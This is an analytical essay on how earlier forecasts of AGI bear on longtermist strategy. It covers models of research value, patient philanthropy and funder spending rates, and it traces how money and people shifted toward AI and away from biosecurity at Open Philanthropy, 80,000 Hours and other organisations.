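In their main calculations, they assumed that the stock of research as a whole loses about 3 percent of its value a year. That leaves 74 percent after ten years and 41 percent after thirty, so this depreciation alone makes today's research worth 1.8 times as much if AGI arrives in ten years rather than thirty. They assumed that influence over AI developers fades much faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years, because the companies that safety advocates know today may not be the ones that build AGI. About 8 percent of that influence would remain after ten years, and less than a tenth of a percent after thirty.

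### Careers and institutions need years to pay off

Some work is more useful when there is a long time left to benefit from it. Ord's examples were changing the direction of a whole effort, improving one's own abilities, and recruiting others. He thought an extra hour of early movement-building could easily produce a hundred hours of work later. He also noted that some research has to proceed in stages, but he was unsure how many years this requires. He advised concentrating on recruiting, learning and choosing priorities for the following decade, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. That advice is much less useful to someone who expects AGI within ten years.

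Recruiting someone today may help no more if AI arrives later, even though the recruit has longer to bring in others. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at between 10 and 25 percent a year. At 15 percent, one extra recruit becomes about 4 people after ten years and 66 after thirty. But if the rest of the field grows at the same rate, it will be about sixteen times larger after thirty years than after ten, and on Cotton-Barratt's curve each person will then contribute a sixteenth as much. A recruit who makes the field 1 percent larger today therefore leaves it 1 percent larger whenever AI arrives, and adds the same amount to the chance of success. This is the middle row of the example, in which a nearer date changes nothing.

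Cotton-Barratt used this reasoning in a second model, which treats work on early arrival and work on late arrival as separate research fields. His colleagues thought that about three times as much past work had gone into late arrival, so the early field was easier to enlarge by 1 percent. Multiplying 3 by the 0.22 odds of early arrival gives 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable. Work on early arrival becomes more valuable once the odds of early arrival exceed 1 to 3, or a 25 percent chance if AI arrives within seventy years. Odds of 0.22 equal a chance of about 18 percent, so a small change in timelines would make both of his models favour early arrival. He also thought the second model overvalued work on late arrival, because it assumes that growth continues at the same rate until AI comes.

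Other projects do belong in the bottom row. MacAskill and Taylor mention outreach to high school and college students, support for politicians who may reach influential positions after a decade in junior ones, and building a field of AI safety in China. An eighteen-year-old may need five years of training before contributing much to technical research, which is half of a ten-year timeline. If AGI arrives before these projects produce results, the investment is lost, and a shorter timeline makes that more likely.

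### What is the future worth if humanity keeps control?

MacAskill and Taylor accept the two usual arguments for concentrating on early arrival. Fewer people will have worked on the problem, and the risk of a takeover is probably higher because AI abilities would increase faster and leave less time to react. They weigh these against two other considerations. Resources and understanding grow over a longer wait, and preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a few people then seize power for themselves, or if a war or an engineered pandemic destroys civilization. The formula above leaves out the second consideration because it counts every prevented catastrophe as equally valuable.

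They compared three dates by which AI might be able to do all AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, they estimated the chance of a near-best future if AI doesn't take over. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier problems have been avoided. Taylor's figure comes first.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than twenty people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
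| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They think well about their values and bargain well with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

(The published products for 2045 are 0.14 and 0.043, which differ slightly from what the factors give.)

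On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in 2035 as in 2027, so work on the 2027 scenario has to reduce the risk of takeover by proportionally more to be equally valuable. The future looks worse in 2027 mainly because a sudden jump in AI abilities makes extreme concentration of power more likely. It looks worse in 2045 because China is more likely to lead by then, and the authors think power would be more concentrated if it did.

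The numbers deserve little weight. MacAskill and Taylor initially expected the future to look best with the longest timelines, and they thought they might have ranked 2027 highest if they had made the same estimates on another day. Their totals for 2027 also differ from each other nearly fivefold, a much larger gap than either of them estimates between dates. Their more important point is that work can do a great deal to prevent a takeover in one scenario and still achieve less than it would in another scenario with a better future.

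The answer also depends on what someone can contribute. Forethought suggests that researchers and policy experts who already know the field can reduce the risk more if AI arrives early, by enough to make up for the difference in value, because they can start today and skilled people would be scarce. Funders, by contrast, can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety in a year or two. A longer timeline gives organizations time to grow and makes a slower transition more likely, in which funders might pay for large amounts of research by AI systems that are about as capable as humans and still under control.

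MacAskill and Taylor therefore recommend that people trying to prevent a takeover focus on scenarios where advanced AI arrives within two to ten years, with direct work aimed at the earlier part of that range and funding at the later part. They recommend that people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, focus on scenarios where it arrives more than ten years from now. Humanity is more likely to keep control of AI in those scenarios, so the improvements are more likely to matter.

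If they are right, moving the expected date from 2050 to 2035 should make both researchers and funders value work against takeover more highly. A further move from 2035 to 2027 would still do so for an experienced researcher, but perhaps not for a foundation. Many longtermists may thus have reacted in the same way to news that should have affected them differently. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, likewise argues that people should specialize even when they agree about the probabilities, with staff at leading AI companies preparing for very early dates and high school students for later ones. (Ord argued in 2026 for planning over a wide range of dates.)

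### The case for waiting

Before timelines shortened, some longtermists questioned whether to spend much money on any current problem. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (September 2019), MacAskill asked whether a longtermist should want an extra unit of resources to go to direct work today or in the future. If someone in the future could do more with it, people today should save or recruit so that they can pass resources on.

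The financial argument for waiting is that invested money compounds. At a 5 percent real return, it grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so $1,000 becomes $17 million, the example in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*. If civilization could last for billions of years, a delay of two centuries loses almost nothing. MacAskill (2020) points out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that if returns exceed economic growth by one percentage point, the fund also becomes seven times as large relative to the world economy over that period.

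In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), the Oxford economist Philip Trammell studied how a patient funder should behave when other funders are less patient. His later paper, *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), found that patient funders often do best to invest everything and spend nothing for a long time. Impatient funders already spend on present needs, so a patient funder can add more by saving for later ones.

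One of MacAskill's two reasons to expect better opportunities in the future was a base rate. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. Raising that chance to one in ten for a particular person takes evidence about ten million times as likely if the person is among that million as if they are not, and he thought that informal arguments about AI or pandemics fell far short of this. He thought it more likely that people who believe they live at the decisive moment have made a mistake.

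MacAskill's other reason is that people keep learning. A well-educated European in 1600 thought that witches could summon storms and had never heard of most existential risks, so we would be glad if that person had left their money to us. Even in 1970 there was little anyone could usefully do about misaligned AI. Researchers learned only in the 2010s how successful deep learning would be, and therefore what kind of safety work to do. He expected future people to know even more, about ethics as well as science.

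One reply to the base-rate argument is that donors today only have to compare the present with times their money can reach, so it may not matter whether someone a million years from now will be more influential. MacAskill conceded this, but thought the present was still unlikely to be the best time even within the next thousand years.

A nearer date for AGI mostly weakens the premise that there is time to wait. If advanced AI lets whoever controls it settle the course of the future, money still invested when it arrives may no longer be able to change anything. Money invested at 5 percent from 2020 grows by a factor of 4.3 by 2050, but only 1.6 by 2030. Little of the case for patience remained even with a date of 2050, because accepting that AGI will settle the future cuts the growth factor from 17,000 to 4.3. Bringing AGI forward by twenty years then cuts it to 1.6.

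Believing that AGI will be decisive weakens the case for saving resources for later far more than believing that it is near, and an earlier forecast doesn't show that AGI will be decisive. Someone who accepts MacAskill's base-rate argument can expect AGI in 2030, think that the future will remain open afterwards, and keep saving. A nearer date more directly weakens his argument from knowledge because it leaves less time to learn, though the last years before AGI may be unusually instructive.

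A shorter timeline can also make waiting a mistake without making today's work more valuable. In the example with two possible dates, suppose that a funder can either spend now or invest at 5 percent a year for twenty years. Investing would multiply the money by 2.65 but lose any chance to help if AI arrives early. Suppose also that, if AI arrives late, a dollar spent after twenty years would help as much as a dollar spent today.

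| | Early arrival has a 20% chance | Early arrival has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Invest for twenty years | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Spend now, if today's work does three times as much in the early case | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Spend now, if it does the same in both cases | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If today's work is three times as effective when AI arrives early, the funder should switch from saving to spending. If it is equally effective in both cases, the funder should still save, but the advantage is much smaller and disappears once the chance of early arrival exceeds about 62 percent. The calculation probably overstates the case for saving, because AI safety may be a much more crowded field in twenty years. The undated essay *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that nobody has a simple model or empirical finding for how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

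### How fast should a funder spend?

Earlier recommendations to spend just over 1 percent of longtermist capital a year were not based on detailed modeling of AI timelines. Cook and Corlouer included timelines when they calculated how much a hypothetical funder, controlling all the money longtermists have set aside for AI risk, should spend each year.

The funder can buy *research*, which helps to make AGI safe, or *influence* over the people who build it. Unspent money earns a return. Research and influence together determine how well prepared the world is, and preparation determines the chance of success along the S-shaped curve described above. The funder tries to maximize

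∫ *p*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*) × *e*^(−*dt*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is again the timeline, *Q*(*t*) is the chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at time *t*, and *d* is a discount rate of 2 percent a year for other disasters that would make the work useless. Returns to spending diminish steeply. Doubling the research budget in a given year adds only 23 percent more new research. Influence also becomes more expensive as other people compete for it, and eventually costs fifty times as much as in 2015.

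The table gives the best average spending rate between 2022 and 2030, as a share of the funder's capital. Where Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure, it shows the range.

| Median date for AGI | Success is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

The community was spending an estimated 3 percent at most, which was below the best rate in every scenario. Moving the median date from 2040 to 2030 raises the best rate from 12 to 30 percent if success is moderately difficult, and by more if it is hard. When the problem is hard and the timeline is long, the funder should save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but a short timeline leaves no time for that, so the funder has to spend quickly.

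Shorter timelines also strengthen the case against spending slowly. In the medium case, the best spending schedule does 39 percent better than spending a constant 4 percent a year if the median date is 2030, but only 12 percent better if it is 2050.

Cook and Corlouer found that a funder who expects AGI soon should rarely save for the unlikely case in which it comes late, even though the money could do more then. Saving makes sense only if the discount rate is low, the problem is hard but becomes much more manageable after a few decades of preparation, and influence either matters little or stays affordable. Even a funder whose median estimate for AGI is 2050 should bet on it arriving early and spend heavily at once if research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence fades or becomes expensive quickly.

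These results are about how quickly to spend money already meant for AI. They don't show that a shorter timeline should move money to AI from other causes. Under Cook and Corlouer's central assumptions, 10 percent more capital raises the discounted chance of success from 31.7 to 33.2 percent. To compare causes, a donor would also need to know how that gain varies with the timeline and what the same money could do elsewhere.

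The model has about forty inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The authors consider its poor handling of research by outsiders its biggest weakness. This matters most for long timelines, because universities, governments and companies would have decades to contribute. Cotton-Barratt's argument for prioritising early arrival rests largely on that outside work, so the model leaves out a main reason why a nearer date might make a funder's money more valuable.

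The financial inputs also went out of date almost immediately. Cook and Corlouer's paper, published in October 2022, assumed that longtermist capital was growing by 20 percent a year. More than half of the $32.3 billion they counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the following month. Without his fortune, their figures imply growth of about 6 percent a year since 2015. They had also tested growth rates of 5 and 10 percent, and found that at those rates the funder should spend more slowly, but still faster than the community was spending at the time.

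## What money and effort moved toward AI, and when?

In the late 2010s, donors in the effective altruism movement gave about as much to biosecurity as to work on AI risk. By 2024 the largest of them, Open Philanthropy, was committing more than five times as much to AI as to biosecurity. It doubled its spending on both the following year, so most of the extra money came after the balance between the two causes had changed.

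| Year | Whose money | AI | Biosecurity | AI ÷ biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | All effective altruist donors | $40 million | $41 million | 1.0 |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | over $1 billion, expected for the full year | over $150 million by September | – |

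The 2019 estimates come from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). 80,000 Hours averaged Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019, because one grant often pays for three or more years of work, and added a guess for smaller donors. AI and biosecurity each received about a tenth of the movement's $416 million, while global health received 44 percent. The later figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). Neither set covers 2020 to 2023, when forecasts of AGI changed most.

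### Did biosecurity lose money?

Open Philanthropy gave $30 million for biosecurity in 2024, about a quarter less than the 2019 figure of $41 million, even before adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough, because the 2019 figure includes other donors and a single year's grants can be unusually low. But Longterm Wiki's summary of the biosecurity fund's homepage puts the fund's total giving at over $260 million since it began, and nine years at $41 million would come to about $370 million. Unless the homepage is well out of date, the fund must have given much less than $41 million in some years.

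The online tally *Historical EA Funding Data 2025 Update* suggests stagnation more than decline. A quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants found more money for AI than in the previous five years or so and about the same for other longtermist areas. If so, the money for AI was either new or came from causes outside longtermism. One reader found this hard to believe, because several well-known organizations working on other catastrophic risks had shrunk, including the Cambridge research centre CSER. (The breakdown covers only one funder, so both could be right.)

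In 2025, the first year of the boom, biosecurity funding rose by 117 percent, slightly more than the 109 percent rise for AI. It had more than doubled again by September 2026. Over the whole period since 2019, however, it grew much more slowly than AI funding. If short timelines led the main funder to take money from pandemic prevention, that effect would have to appear before 2025.

Part of the new biosecurity money may be a response to AI. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals Biosecurity*, which closed in May 2026, lists viruses engineered with AI tools among the biggest threats. A grant to contain such a virus counts as biosecurity in the table, even if the funder made it because of what AI might soon be able to do.

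There was also more money to give. In March 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reported that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was approaching its founders' planned level of spending. A year later, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Good Ventures was eager to give faster, and giving from other donors had more than doubled to over $200 million. Total giving rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, so the AI budget would have grown considerably even if AI's share had stayed the same. That share rose from roughly a quarter to roughly a third.

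### What counts as spending on AI?

The apparent size of the shift depends on which grants count as AI grants. Open Philanthropy's database listed $3.6 million for research on AI trends at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but it listed $2.3 million for AI fellowships at the training organization ERA under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Counting only the first category leaves out much of the money spent on training people to work on AI.

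The $168 million for 2024 covers technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding, which includes training and recruitment. Technical AI safety alone received $46 million that year and $157 million in 2025. If we compare the $46 million with the $40 million for 2019, AI funding barely grew in five years, and the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding rose only to 1.5. If we use the $168 million, AI funding quadrupled and the ratio rose to 5.6. The 2019 category was broader than technical research but left out at least some fieldbuilding, so a like-for-like ratio is probably between 1.5 and 5.6.

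Recent totals also count multi-year grants in the year the funder approves them. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization. It also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. The three grants total nearly $300 million, some of which the recipients will spend in 2027 or later. Even so, giving did accelerate suddenly. In March 2026 Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. But in August alone it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025.

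Adding up the grants in the funder's public database would understate the recent growth. A contributor to *Historical EA Funding Data 2025 Update* warned that the database might be missing as much as half of the funder's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, because many grants appear late or not at all. The funder's published annual totals are a better guide, although outsiders can't check which grants they include.

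### Other funders

The smaller longtermist funders for which figures exist are at least as concentrated on AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, gave out $34.3 million in 2025. Garcia (2025), in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, counts about $29 million for AI and $2.5 million for biosecurity. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $50 million that year. According to Longview's *Join 2000 People Donating Through the ECF*, the six 2025 grants from its public fund went mostly to AI policy and research, including research on whether AI could make biological attacks easier.

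Together, these two funders moved less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI in 2025. Their choices affect biosecurity organizations looking for a second donor more than they affect the overall totals.

Total longtermist funding didn't rise immediately after forecasted AI timelines shortened. A reader of the online tally calculated that this funding was 13 percent lower in 2024 than in 2022, after inflation. In between, FTX had gone bankrupt, which cost the movement one of its two largest sources of money. The tally's author later revised the 2024 figures upward, added more funders, and no longer thought that effective altruist funding as a whole was declining. Even so, there was no clear surge in longtermist giving in 2023 or 2024 comparable to the sharp change in forecasts.

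### Where people worked

By 2019, people had shifted toward AI much more than money had. 80,000 Hours combined survey answers with an estimate of the movement's size and concluded that about 430 highly engaged members worked on AI and 96 on biosecurity. These headcounts are rough, and 80,000 Hours later found that it had mislabelled the group they were based on. But the ratio of 4.5 to 1 comes directly from the survey, in which AI made up 18 percent of the most engaged respondents' work and biosecurity 4 percent.

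To add money and labour together, 80,000 Hours valued a year of anyone's work at $100,000, while warning that this could be wrong by a factor of ten. By this measure, AI received $83 million worth of resources in 2019 and biosecurity received $51 million. The movement was therefore already putting more into AI than into biosecurity before GPT-3, and the difference came entirely from labour.

There's no equally broad count for later years, but one training programme gives an idea of the growth. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project in California that later became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. By early 2026 it was running several cohorts a year of about 100 people each, and one such cohort would have added almost a quarter to the 2019 headcount. It was admitting 4 to 7 percent of applicants and reported that over 80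 percent of its alumni worked full-time in AI safety and security.

### What members and leaders wanted

Leaders of the movement also wanted a shift toward AI before most of the forecasts changed. In 2020, the organizers of an annual meeting of senior staff asked participants how the movement should divide its money and labour. On average, they gave AI 28 percent, more than double the 13 percent that 80,000 Hours estimated it actually received. They gave biosecurity 9 percent, close to its estimated actual share of 8 percent. Many participants worked for longtermist organizations, which probably raised the figure for AI. But a similar meeting in 2019 had produced much the same results, so GPT-3 can't explain them.

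Ordinary members changed their minds more gradually. In the EA Survey, which anyone in the movement can answer, respondents rate each cause from "no resources" to "top priority". In *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, global poverty ranked first, AI third and biosecurity fifth. AI and biosecurity had both risen by the next surveys. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, analysed about 3,000 responses from November and December 2022 and found global poverty, AI and biosecurity almost level at the top. A randomly chosen respondent was about as likely to rate AI above biosecurity as the reverse.

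Ratings of AI and biosecurity diverged only after that. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, report that AI's rating rose again while biosecurity's fell. Among roughly 1,850 respondents, 35 percent called AI the top priority, compared with 15 percent for biosecurity. Another 47 percent considered biosecurity a near-top priority, so the gap is more about which cause should come first than about whether biosecurity deserves support.

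The timing fits the idea that shorter timelines raised AI above biosecurity in members' opinions, but other explanations fit too. Biosecurity's rating jumped between 2020 and 2022, probably in part because of COVID-19, and may have dropped again as the pandemic receded. The 2024 sample was also about 40 percent smaller, and because highly engaged members rate AI higher than others do, a change in who answers can change the average. AI's rating had also been climbing since the survey began in 2015, including in years when forecasts of AGI's arrival barely changed or moved later.

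The wording of the rating question has stayed almost the same since 2015, but questions about dividing resources have changed. In a supplementary survey of about 600 people, from December 2023 to January 2024, respondents on average wanted 23 percent of the movement's resources to go to AI and 16 percent to all other existential risks together. Even after ChatGPT and GPT-4, this was a smaller share for AI than the leaders had wanted in 2020. The 2024 survey asked only about broad groups of causes, so its figure of about 35 percent for longtermist causes doesn't show how much respondents meant for AI.

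### 80,000 Hours chooses AGI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016 while continuing to research careers in many other fields. In March 2025, it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the transition to a world with AGI go well. Many of its staff already considered AI the most important problem, so the announcement mainly changed how they would spend their time.

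Its first reason was that it considered AGI by 2030 "plausible", though far from guaranteed. Five years earlier, most of its staff would have predicted a much later date. It based this view on how fast the inputs to AI development were growing and on the speed of recent progress. It also thought there was limited time to influence AGI before governments and companies settled on laws and norms. And it believed it could help more people use that time, in a field where little work had been done relative to the size of the risk.

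The new strategy at 80,000 Hours affected some programmes more than others. Career advisers already gave preference to people interested in AI, so little changed for them. The podcast, which had covered a wide range of subjects, would have to narrow its focus. Listing a job outside AI takes little time, so the job board kept such jobs but became more selective about them. Writing an article takes much longer, and 80,000 Hours told readers not to expect new ones on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. It would also do little or no research on careers in other fields, and less work to build the effective altruism community.

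80,000 Hours kept biosecurity partly in scope. Existing articles remained online, though perhaps less prominently, and it still planned to advise people on biosecurity "in a world of transformative AI". When choosing what to work on, staff would ask how much it helped AI go better, and work on pandemic risks that AI makes worse could qualify. 80,000 Hours said that work like its recent update on mirror bacteria, which had no direct connection to AI, would need a judgment call. It acknowledged that other causes would become more neglected as it focused on AI, and suggested that someone start a separate organization for careers in biosecurity or nuclear security.

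Some readers wanted 80,000 Hours to do its AGI work under a separate name, so that the original organization could keep serving people interested in other causes. 80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website and might still create one. But it had to decide how to use its existing staff and audience, and it felt that its website didn't convey how urgent it thought AI was.

80,000 Hours revised the date in its announcement less than a year later. According to a footnote in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it replaced "AGI by 2030" with "within the next decade" after January 2026. It still considered 2030 plausible, but now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gave neither period more than a 50 percent chance. It kept its strategy because it had said in advance that it would need fairly strong reasons to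 change it, and it apparently didn't consider a shift of a few years enough.

### MacAskill's third way

By October 2025, effective altruism's founders and members were arguing about whether any of the movement would remain distinct from AI safety. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, described two common attitudes. Some people, especially in AI safety, thought effective altruism had done its job and could fade away, while others wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare. He had seen AI safety groups replace effective altruism groups on university campuses.

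MacAskill proposed that the movement make the transition to a society with AGI one of its main missions while continuing its work on established causes, including biosecurity. He wanted more people to work on problems that AI safety usually leaves out, such as the moral status of AI systems, AI-driven persuasion, and the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power. He suggested that about 15 percent of the movement's people work mainly on causes outside the established ones, and that this share later rise to 30 percent or more. These other causes might also make up 30 percent of its teaching material, and the transition to AGI as a whole might make up about half of its online debate.

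This would move effort toward AI but away from AI safety, a distinction that a count of "people working on AI" would miss. MacAskill thought an additional person would generally do more good in one of these neglected areas than in technical safety research, which already had training programmes and employers offering as much as $1 million a year. He preferred to treat AI as a set of predictions that affect almost every cause, including global poverty, rather than as a separate cause.

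MacAskill also complained that very few people were still looking for new causes that deserved attention, because most were busy with the problems they had already chosen. Other members took the 80,000 Hours announcement as a sign that the movement considered the comparison of causes finished. Survey results partly support this. In 2019 respondents ranked research into comparing causes second, ahead of AI, and it made up about 10 percent of the most engaged members' work. The rating for this research fell between 2020 and 2024. 80,000 Hours said it had compared the causes and reached a conclusion, which it was prepared to revise.

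### Which moves came before the forecasts fell?

Forecast dates moved much earlier between early 2022 and October 2023. Longtermists made some of their decisions about AI before that change and others after it. The Metaculus dates in the table are for the general question.

| Date | Forecasts of AGI | Money and effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | AI researchers say 2061 | Open Philanthropy starts funding AI safety; 80,000 Hours ranks AI first |
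| 2019–2020 | Researchers still say about 2060 | AI and biosecurity receive equal funding, but over four times as many people work on AI; leaders want AI's share to double |
| Early 2022 to spring 2023 | Metaculus falls from 2057 to 2031 | FTX goes bankrupt |
| October 2023 | Researchers say 2047 | |
| 2024 | Researchers say 2042 | Open Philanthropy commits $168 million to AI and $30 million to biosecurity; survey respondents favour AI over biosecurity |
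| March 2025 | Metaculus in the early 2030s | 80,000 Hours concentrates on AGI |
| October 2025 | Metaculus says 2033 | MacAskill publishes his memo |
| 2026 | Metaculus moves between 2030 and 2033 | Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI |

AI became a priority years before timelines shortened. 80,000 Hours ranked it first about six years before the Metaculus forecast dropped, and leaders of the movement wanted to double AI's share two or three years before the drop. Most people working on either AI or biosecurity in 2019 had chosen AI while researchers still expected timelines of four decades.

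The change in the balance of funding is harder to date because the totals for 2019 and 2024 are consistent with two explanations. Open Philanthropy may have moved toward AI gradually from 2020, in line with what its leaders already wanted, or quickly in 2023 and 2024, after forecast timelines shortened.

The large increases in money and the change of strategy at 80,000 Hours came about two years after most of the fall in the Metaculus forecast. Coefficient Giving's planning changed at around the same time. Early in 2025 it set a goal of being able to respond faster if AGI came soon, and later that year Claire Zabel, one of its senior staff, started a team to plan for AGI within a few years. Berger admitted that he had for several years half expected AI progress to slow down. By March 2026 he saw continued fast progress as the default, although the Metaculus date was about the same as three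 years earlier.

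## How much of the move does urgency explain?

Urgency explains very little of why longtermists rank AI first, because they began doing so when most published forecasts still pointed to the middle of the century. It probably explains most of what 80,000 Hours changed in 2025. Shorter timelines could explain anywhere from almost none to all of the growth in AI funding relative to biosecurity, depending on which years funders cared about and how one counts their grants.

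### What Cotra's two forecasts imply

In 2020, Cotra gave probabilities for several dates, which she revised in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). The table compares the two sets to show how much a nearer date adds to the risk over different periods. The last column keeps the conditional risk at 10 percent, an invented figure, so that only the date changes.

| TAI arrives by | Probability in 2020 | Probability in 2022 | Increase | Total risk |
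|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 15% | 35% | 2.3-fold | from 1.5% to 3.5% |
| 2050 | 50% | 60% | 1.2-fold | from 5% to 6% |
| 2100 | almost 80% | not stated, at most 100% | at most about 1.3-fold | from 8% to at most 10% |

Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2100 probably rose by less than the maximum. She wrote in 2022 that if most of her reasons for expecting it fairly soon were wrong, her probability would climb only very slowly to 75 percent.

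Shorter timelines therefore more than doubled the risk for someone planning only as far as 2036, but gave someone concerned with the total risk this century little reason to revise their estimate. On 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale, the risk rose by about 0.7 points up to 2036 and about 0.2 points over the century. Both increases are smaller than the gap that existed before timelines shortened, since Ord's 2020 estimates already put AI about one point above engineered pandemics.

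The value of working on AI probably rose less than 2.3-fold, because that figure assumes that today's work achieves nothing if TAI arrives after 2036. If the work instead removes three times as much risk when TAI arrives by 2036 as when it arrives later in the century, its value rises 1.4- to 1.5-fold.

Carlsmith's revision implies that his estimate of the conditional risk rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2. For anyone who counts risk over the whole century, an increase of that size matters at least as much as Cotra's new dates. But the median estimate of the danger among machine-learning researchers stayed at 5 percent, and Karnofsky lowered the top of his range.

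Karnofsky's timelines shortened much more than Cotra's. His probability of TAI by 2036 rose roughly fivefold after November 2021. As he recalls in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he already gave TAI a two-in-three chance by 2100 at that time, so that probability could rise by half at most. If he came to prioritise AI more strongly over those years, a greater conditional risk is unlikely to be the reason.

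### From forecasts to grants

To compare these changes with the movement of money, one has to assume something about how a funder responds to them. Suppose, as Cotton-Barratt did, that each doubling of work on a problem adds the same amount to the chance of success. A funder who divides a fixed budget between AI (*x*) and biosecurity (*y*) then wants to maximize

*a* × ln *x* + *b* × ln *y*

where *a* and *b* stand for how much risk a doubling of work removes in each field. The last dollar does equal good in both when *a* ÷ *x* = *b* ÷ *y*, so the best ratio of AI to biosecurity funding is *a* ÷ *b*. If AI becomes twice as important and biosecurity stays the same, the ratio should double.

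Between 2019 and 2024, the actual ratio rose from 1.0 to between 1.5 and 5.6, depending on which grants count as AI grants. The next table shows how much of that rise various changes could produce. Because the changes multiply, their shares are on a logarithmic scale, so "half" means that two changes of that size would produce the whole rise.

| Possible cause | Size | Share of a 1.5-fold rise | Share of a 5.6-fold rise |
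|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's new dates, counting arrival by 2100 | at most 1.25-fold | just over half | an eighth |
| Cotra's new dates, counting arrival by 2036 | 2.3-fold | all | half |
| Karnofsky's new dates, counting arrival by 2036 | about 5-fold | all | over nine tenths |
| A doubling of conditional risk | 2-fold | all | two fifths |
| Funders carrying out what leaders wanted in 2020 | 1.9-fold | all | almost two fifths |

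The last entry comes from the 2020 meeting of senior staff in effective altruism. They wanted AI to receive about 3.1 times as many resources as biosecurity, while 80,000 Hours estimated that it was receiving 1.6 times as many. These figures combine money and labour, so they are only a rough guide to how leaders wanted grant money divided.

If the ratio rose only 1.5-fold, catching up with those earlier wishes would more than account for the rise, and the later fall in forecast dates need not have contributed. If it rose 5.6-fold, catching up leaves a further 2.9-fold increase to explain. Cotra's dates can't quite explain that, even for a funder who counts only the years to 2036, but Karnofsky's can. Cotra's figures stop in 2022, though, and her dates may have moved closer by 2024. This calculation shows which causes were large enough to matter, but finding out which ones did requires looking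 at what the people involved have written.

### What the people who made the decisions say

80,000 Hours is the clearest case of urgency. It had ranked AI first since 2016, so a new comparison of causes can't explain why it changed its strategy in 2025, and the first reason it gave was a nearer expected date for AGI. It also suggested that readers working on any cause check whether their actions matched their timelines and consider work that produces results sooner. That advice follows from a nearer date, not from a belief that AI had become more dangerous. But its points about unsettled laws and the small amount of existing work would hold even if AGI were coming in 2045.

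At Open Philanthropy the connection between dates and money was looser. Cotra wrote in 2022 that her new dates should in theory move money toward AI from areas such as biological risk. In practice she thought this made no difference, because the funder had already wanted to spend more on AI and was short of people to find and assess grants. She expected the biggest change in her own behaviour to be that she would speak more forcefully about urgency when trying to recruit people. (She later had a more direct say over the money. According to 80,000 Hours, she led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024.)

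If staff time was the limit, shorter timelines could increase spending only by getting people to join sooner or work faster. But staff time may have been the limit for only a few months after Cotra wrote. FTX collapsed that November, and Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments and then raised the standard that grants had to meet, partly because Meta's share price had fallen. With less money available, Cotra's theoretical trade-off between AI and biological risk became a practical one. Biosecurity's low total in 2024 is as consistent with the funder keeping to a ranking it already had as with it favouring AI because of shorter timelines.

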